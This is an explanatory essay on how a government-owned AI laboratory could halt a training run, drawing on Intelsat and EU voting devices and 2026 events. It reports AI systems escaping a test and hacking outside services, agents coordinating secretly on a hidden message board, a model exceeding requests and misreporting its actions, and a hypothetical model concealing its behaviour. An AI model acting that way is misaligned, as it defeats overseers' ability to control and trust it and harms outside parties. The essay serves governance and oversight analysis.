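Voting rules differ widely among existing scientific collaborations. According to Forethought's informal review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each state one vote and normally decides by majority. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contribution, so the EU has about 46% of the vote and each of the six other members about 9%. But it requires unanimity on the budget and the choice of director-general, so any member can veto either. A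 "CERN for AI" with weighted votes and supermajorities would fall between these two systems.

### How the power to block faded at Intelsat

Forethought took much of its plan from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Under Intelsat's 1964 founding agreement, a minority's power to block a decision shrank after 60 days, a rule that neither AI plan includes.

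The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published by the UK Foreign Office in 1966, gave each member votes equal to its percentage share of the costs. The United States had 61, Britain 8.4, and France and Germany 6.1 each. A committee had to try for unanimity, but if that failed, it could decide most matters by a majority of the votes cast. For fourteen important matters, the supporters' votes had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5. The United States therefore needed support from other members with at least 12.5 votes to pass any of these decisions. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass one without the United States.

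If the committee had not approved certain proposals within 60 days, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5. This applied to the choice of satellite system for global coverage, and to budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the project. The margin stayed at 12.5 for other matters on the list, such as the price of using the satellites.

The negotiators deliberately set the lower figure at 8.5 votes, exactly the combined total of Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2). The European members had the other 30.5. During the first 60 days, the Europeans could together block a proposal, because the three non-European allies couldn't supply the 12.5 votes the United States needed. After that, the United States could go ahead with those three alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the rule was meant to prevent a permanent European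 block. The United States had insisted on bringing the three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

The reduced margin still limited the United States. If Japan had sided with the Europeans, the remaining two allies would have had only 6.5 votes, and the proposal would have stayed blocked until somebody changed sides. So the Europeans could maintain a block by winning over one of the three. The rule gave them two months to do that or to negotiate a change in the proposal, while the Americans looked for support in Europe.

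As new members joined, they could receive up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. At that limit, the United States would have kept just over half of the votes, but Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7.1 between them, too few to supply the 8.5 by themselves. The United States would have needed a newcomer or a European as well as these three.

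In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. As with the Council of the EU, the votes don't show whether the Europeans gave way because their power to block decisions would weaken after 60 days, or whether the Americans made concessions to avoid the wait.

Intelsat is a precedent for blocking power that weakens over time, though only for decisions to start something. Members could delay a contract or a launch, but the agreement gave none of them a right to switch off a satellite already in orbit. In a joint AI laboratory, the same rule would let a group of members delay approval of a new training run for a fixed period, after which a smaller coalition could approve it. The laboratory would need a separate provision for stopping a run already under way.

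The founders of Intelsat also agreed to replace the arrangement later. The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because they expected, correctly, to be in a stronger position once their own technology had improved. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Important board decisions needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three members. The second option meant that the United States could no longer block a decision alone.

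Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise of new terms, due within five years of the creation of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The smaller founders would take a bigger risk than the Europeans did in 1964. Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow, in which case the United States would have less reason to give up control when the new talks began.

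## Where the EU devices fail as models for halting a training run

When an EU device holds up a draft law, the old law stays in force while governments argue. But a training run is already under way when a worrying result appears, so training continues during the argument. A laboratory that copied an EU device without allowing for this might still be discussing a model after its training had finished.

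### A worrying result on day 30

In a hypothetical case, nine states with equal populations own a laboratory, and on day 0 they approve a 90-day training run. On day 30 a test suggests that the partly trained model has learned to conceal what it is doing. One member takes this seriously, but the other eight think the test is faulty and want to continue. The nine leaders cannot meet before day 45.

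Under the EU's ordinary voting rule, a decision in this laboratory needs six votes, because five members together have less than 65% of the population. Any four members can block a decision.

None of the EU devices would stop a training run if the founders copied it word for word. The members approved the whole run on day 0, so on day 30 there is no draft to suspend and no vote to prevent. The objector would have to propose a new decision to stop the run and find five other votes for it. The criminal law brake could even protect the run, because if six members agreed to propose a stop, one member that wanted the model could suspend their proposal, and the training would finish long before the leaders' four months ended.

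The founders can avoid this by making the approval lapse on day 30 unless members renew it, so that any delay in renewal also delays the training.

| Copied rule | If one approval covers all 90 days | If approval lapses on day 30 | Who decides next after the lapse | When training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law brake | Training continues | Training stops | The leaders, by consensus; if they disagree, any three members can go ahead | Between day 45 and day 150 |
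| Ioannina mechanism | Training continues during the talks | Training continues, because members must vote on time | The members, by six votes | It never stops |
| Luxembourg veto | Training continues | Training stops only if three others support the objector | The members, once one of the four changes sides | No fixed date |
| Foreign policy brake | Training continues | Training stops | A mediator, then the leaders, unanimously | When the objector agrees |

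With the criminal law brake, the objector declares on day 30 that continuing would affect something fundamental. Nobody can refuse the request, so training stops. If the leaders reach a consensus on day 45, the members renew the approval, and the remaining 60 days of training end on day 105. If the leaders disagree, a third of the members can go ahead, as nine of 27 can in the EU. The eight could announce on day 45 that they are doing so, and also finish on day 105. If the leaders use their full four months, training resumes on day 150 and ends on day 210. In each case the eight still get their model, between 15 and 120 days late.

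The foreign policy brake is much stronger. The objector states its vital reasons on day 30, the members take no vote, and a mediator with no deadline looks for a solution. Six members can refer the matter to the leaders on day 45, but the leaders must be unanimous, so the objector can refuse there too. On day 90 the model is still a third trained. This is the only one of the four rules that lets a lone member stop the run for as long as it likes, so it also gives that member the most leverage for unrelated demands.

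The Luxembourg veto depends on allies, so it does not protect a member that is alone in recognising a danger. Unless three other members also withhold their votes on day 30, the rest renew the approval and training continues without a break, much as the Council went ahead with farm prices in 1982. If three do, the run stops until one of the four changes sides.

The objector can't invoke the Ioannina mechanism alone, because one member has only 11% of the population and the trigger is 19.25%. With one ally, it can demand further discussion. If a single approval covers the whole run, training continues during that discussion. Some researchers have taken "reasonable time" to mean three months, in which case the talks could last until day 120, a month after training ended. If the approval lapses on day 30, that date is a legal deadline. The mechanism can't delay a vote past a legal deadline,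 so the members vote that day and the training continues.

### How one company halted its own work

OpenAI halted work on safety grounds twice in 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the August pause as the company's first of this kind. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and four other services. OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. An internal policy already committed the company to pausing development at that point.

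OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and continued with smaller ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had not said when the largest run would resume.

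OpenAI also introduced a much faster procedure, under which it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects suspicious activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In the invented laboratory with a single 90-day approval, training would continue despite such doubt, because the objector has to win a vote to stop it.

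The second halt concerned a release. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that the company had planned to launch it in October. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), tests had found that the model might do more than a user had asked and then misreport what it had done.

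Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier than interrupting a training run. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had new models. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In both cases a single management had the test results, set the standard, controlled the computers and accepted the cost, so it didn't need to persuade another owner. But it could also have decided to go ahead, and no outside owner had a right to stop it. It was also judging its own product while the company prepared for an expected stock market listing. A halt right for member states would provide an outside check on such decisions, but it would divide among nine governments the powers that let OpenAI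 act quickly.

### Four months in a fast-moving field

A four-month suspension is short by the standards of EU lawmaking, but AI companies can make a lot of progress in that time. The most detailed evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's Claude models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, four months bring about as much progress as eight months did then.

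The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Four months would then equal about four and a half to almost twelve months of earlier progress. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. But even at the lowest estimate, a laboratory that halted for four months would lose at least four months of progress at the old rate.

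Google's releases are further evidence of this. According to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, the company would release nine or ten in four months. Counting releases exaggerates the progress, though, since Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence.

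Google also shows that a laboratory can survive a long delay. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that the company's flagship model, expected in June, had still not appeared, and that Google's best model ranked tenth on the same index. In November Neon ranked third. But Google kept releasing smaller models while the flagship was late, so it lost less than a laboratory would if its only large run stopped.

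Research would also continue while the computers were stopped. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats progress in AI capabilities as the product of computing power and better methods. A halt would stop computing for one model, but researchers could go on improving the methods with help from the models they already had. Cotra reports an informal estimate by Anthropic staff that internal models make them work about twelve times as fast. If the invented laboratory saw a similar speedup, its researchers might prefer on day 150 to start again with a better design than to finish a model planned five months earlier. A halt meant to make the laboratory safer would therefore have to cover some of the research on methods too.

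### Judging a model without the test results

A minister who dislikes a draft directive can read it and ask lawyers what it would do. But a government can learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights, so it has to rely on tests, which the laboratory usually runs. A right to stop training is of little use to a member that doesn't see the results, or sees them only after the laboratory's managers have summarised them.

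Access to unpublished information can change a reviewer's conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

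Readers of METR's published assessment of Anthropic's research can't check its conclusions in the same way. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Governments that jointly own a laboratory may also have national companies that compete with one another, so each would have a similar reason to keep some results from the rest, including results that another government might need to justify a halt.

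Investigators need time even when they have good access. METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. If the invented laboratory commissioned a study of that length on day 30, the study would end on day 107. Without a halt, training would have finished on day 90. The treaty's four months are therefore roughly long enough for a thorough investigation, but a halt of that length could also seriously damage a laboratory with rivals. A shorter halt would force members to decide on weaker evidence.

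The evidence may also be getting weaker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Developers also don't always know what their models are doing. Forlini reports that, before the July hack, OpenAI's AI agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that the company's employees did not know about. No member state could have asked for test results on something the laboratory had not noticed.

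### Control of the computers and the others going ahead

Governments in the Council often hesitate to outvote a member state because they need it to carry out the decision. Hungary and Poland lost the legal argument over relocating asylum seekers and still took in nobody. A laboratory member cannot obstruct a training run in this way unless it hosts the computers or supplies something else the run depends on. If it does neither, the remaining eight members can ignore its objection and continue training without its help.

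The objector could go to court, but a ruling would probably come after the run had ended, just as the relocation ruling came too late for that scheme. A halt right would therefore have to work through the equipment as well as the laboratory's statutes. A US bill supported by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require AI companies to be able to switch off, slow down or suspend their models at any time. Such a requirement would make a stop technically possible, but the members would still have to agree who could order one. Whatever they agreed, the state hosting the data centre could cut the power itself, or refuse to when the other eight voted to stop.

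The criminal law brake causes a different problem because it lets willing states go ahead without the objector. A state that stays out of a directive on money laundering keeps its own criminal code, so it gets most of what it wanted. Staying out of a training run, however, spares a state the cost but not necessarily the danger. OpenAI's models hacked five outside services from a test environment, before any question of public release arose. If eight states resume training on day 45 and the model turns out to be as dangerous as the ninth feared, the ninth is as exposed as the others and may also have lost its access to the test results.

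Without the release valve, the other eight members would need the objector's consent to resume the run, which would give the objector leverage over them. The eight might also leave the laboratory and restart the run on their own computers, unless an enforceable agreement barred them from training such models elsewhere. Companies outside the laboratory would carry on. OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. OpenAI has also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

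As a compromise, the other members could continue with less dangerous work. OpenAI did this when it kept its largest run on hold but carried on with smaller training runs and evaluations. In the example, the eight could use the idle computers to test copies of the model saved before day 30, which might help settle the dispute. This would work only if the members could agree which work was safe, and a long series of small runs might eventually produce the model that the halt was meant to delay.

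### False alarms and missed dangers

The number of members needed to stop a run affects both how often it stops for a false alarm and how often a real danger is missed. Suppose the nine members judge independently at each review, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no danger and a 50% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one member can stop the run, it will stop at 37% of the reviews where there is no danger, because the chance that none of the nine raises a false alarm is 0.95^9, or 63%. At least one member will notice a real danger in 99.8% of cases, because the chance that all nine miss it is 0.5^9, or 0.2%.

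| Members needed to stop the run | Chance of a false halt | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 99.8% |
| Two | 7.1% | 98% |
| Three | 0.8% | 91% |
| Four | 0.06% | 74.6% |

Requiring a second member removes about four fifths of the false halts and lets through fewer than two more real dangers in a hundred. On these assumptions, if one review in a hundred involves a real danger, letting a single member call a halt is better than requiring two only if missing a danger is at least 1,700 times as bad as halting for nothing. Someone who expects a missed danger to kill many people could accept that ratio, but someone mainly worried about a faulty product would not. Requiring three members would be better than requiring two only if the ratio were below about 90.

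Each review in a run adds another chance of a false halt. With reviews on days 30 and 60, a one-member trigger would cause at least one false halt in 60% of harmless runs. If each halt lasted the treaty's full four months, a harmless review would delay the run by an average of 44 days. A 14-day limit would cut the average delay to about five days. If only one review in a hundred involves a real danger, about 37 of every 38 halts under a one-member trigger would be false, and governments might soon stop taking halts seriously.

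The members' judgements are probably less independent than assumed here. If all nine read the same laboratory report, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If they always agreed, nine members would judge no better than one, so false halts would fall to 5% but half of all real dangers would be missed. If they shared one judgement at half of the reviews and judged independently at the rest, a one-member trigger would produce false halts 21% of the time and catch 75% of real dangers. Letting members run their own tests may therefore protect them better than giving more of them a right to halt.

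Governments may also object for reasons unrelated to safety, as Cyprus did when it held up sanctions on Belarus to get action on Turkey. If one of the nine members raises an alarm at every review to extract concessions, and one alarm is enough to halt a run, every run stops. If two alarms are required, an honest mistake by any of the other eight causes a false halt, which happens 34% of the time. Requiring three alarms reduces that chance to about 6%.

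Strategic silence does the opposite. If four of the nine members want the model so much that they never object, the chance that at least two members recognise a real danger and object is 81%, down from 98% with nine honest members. Others might keep quiet because they expect somebody else to object and take the blame for the delay. A high threshold therefore protects the laboratory from members that want leverage, but makes it more vulnerable to members that want the model however dangerous it is.

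### What may carry over

Some parts of the EU devices could still be useful to a laboratory if its founders adapted them.

| Feature | Where the EU uses it | What it could mean on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Foreign policy brake | The objector names the test result, the danger it fears and the evidence that would satisfy it |
| Automatic referral upwards | Criminal law and social security brakes | The dispute leaves the laboratory's managers and goes to ministers or leaders |
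| Fixed expiry | Criminal law and social security brakes | The halt ends after a set number of days unless members extend it |
| Lower threshold for delay than for refusal | Ioannina mechanism | One or two members can pause the run, but ending it takes more |

The requirement to give reasons would help the other eight members most if the objector also had to say what would change its mind, because they could then run the test it wanted. But a government looking for leverage can usually find a plausible reason, as Hungary's vetoes suggest, and almost any model will do badly on some test. By contrast, an honest member whose warning came from an intelligence service might be unable to explain it to the other eight governments.

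Automatic referral moves the decision from managers, who may be judged on whether they finish the run, to leaders who know less about the model. EU leaders can settle a dispute over a directive by changing the text, and a compromise that everyone accepts is a success, but whether a model conceals what it is doing is a question of fact. Leaders could end that dispute by offering the objector more computing time for its own researchers, without reducing the danger. Technical experts could report to the leaders first, but judging by METR's eleven weeks, they would probably need longer than a short halt allows.

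A fixed expiry stops one member from blocking the run indefinitely, but the danger may outlast the deadline. OpenAI put its largest run on hold without naming a date, which made sense if it didn't know how long the safety work would take. The founders would also have to choose what happens at the deadline. If the run resumes automatically, the eight can attend the talks without seriously considering the objector's evidence. If the run ends for good, as a draft law does under the social security brake, the objector has no reason to negotiate.

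Separate thresholds would fit the calculation above fairly well. One member could pause the run for 14 days, for instance, and three could extend the pause. A single false alarm would delay the run by two weeks, while three members would support a longer stop in only 0.8% of harmless reviews. Members could also use the 14 days for further tests to inform their decision on an extension.

This arrangement is weak because members can call pauses one after another. If each of the nine members could call one 14-day pause, together they could stop the run for 126 days, slightly longer than the treaty's four months. The founders could limit the total length of all one-member pauses, but a member that badly wanted the model could then use up the allowance on trivial objections before anyone else had a serious one.
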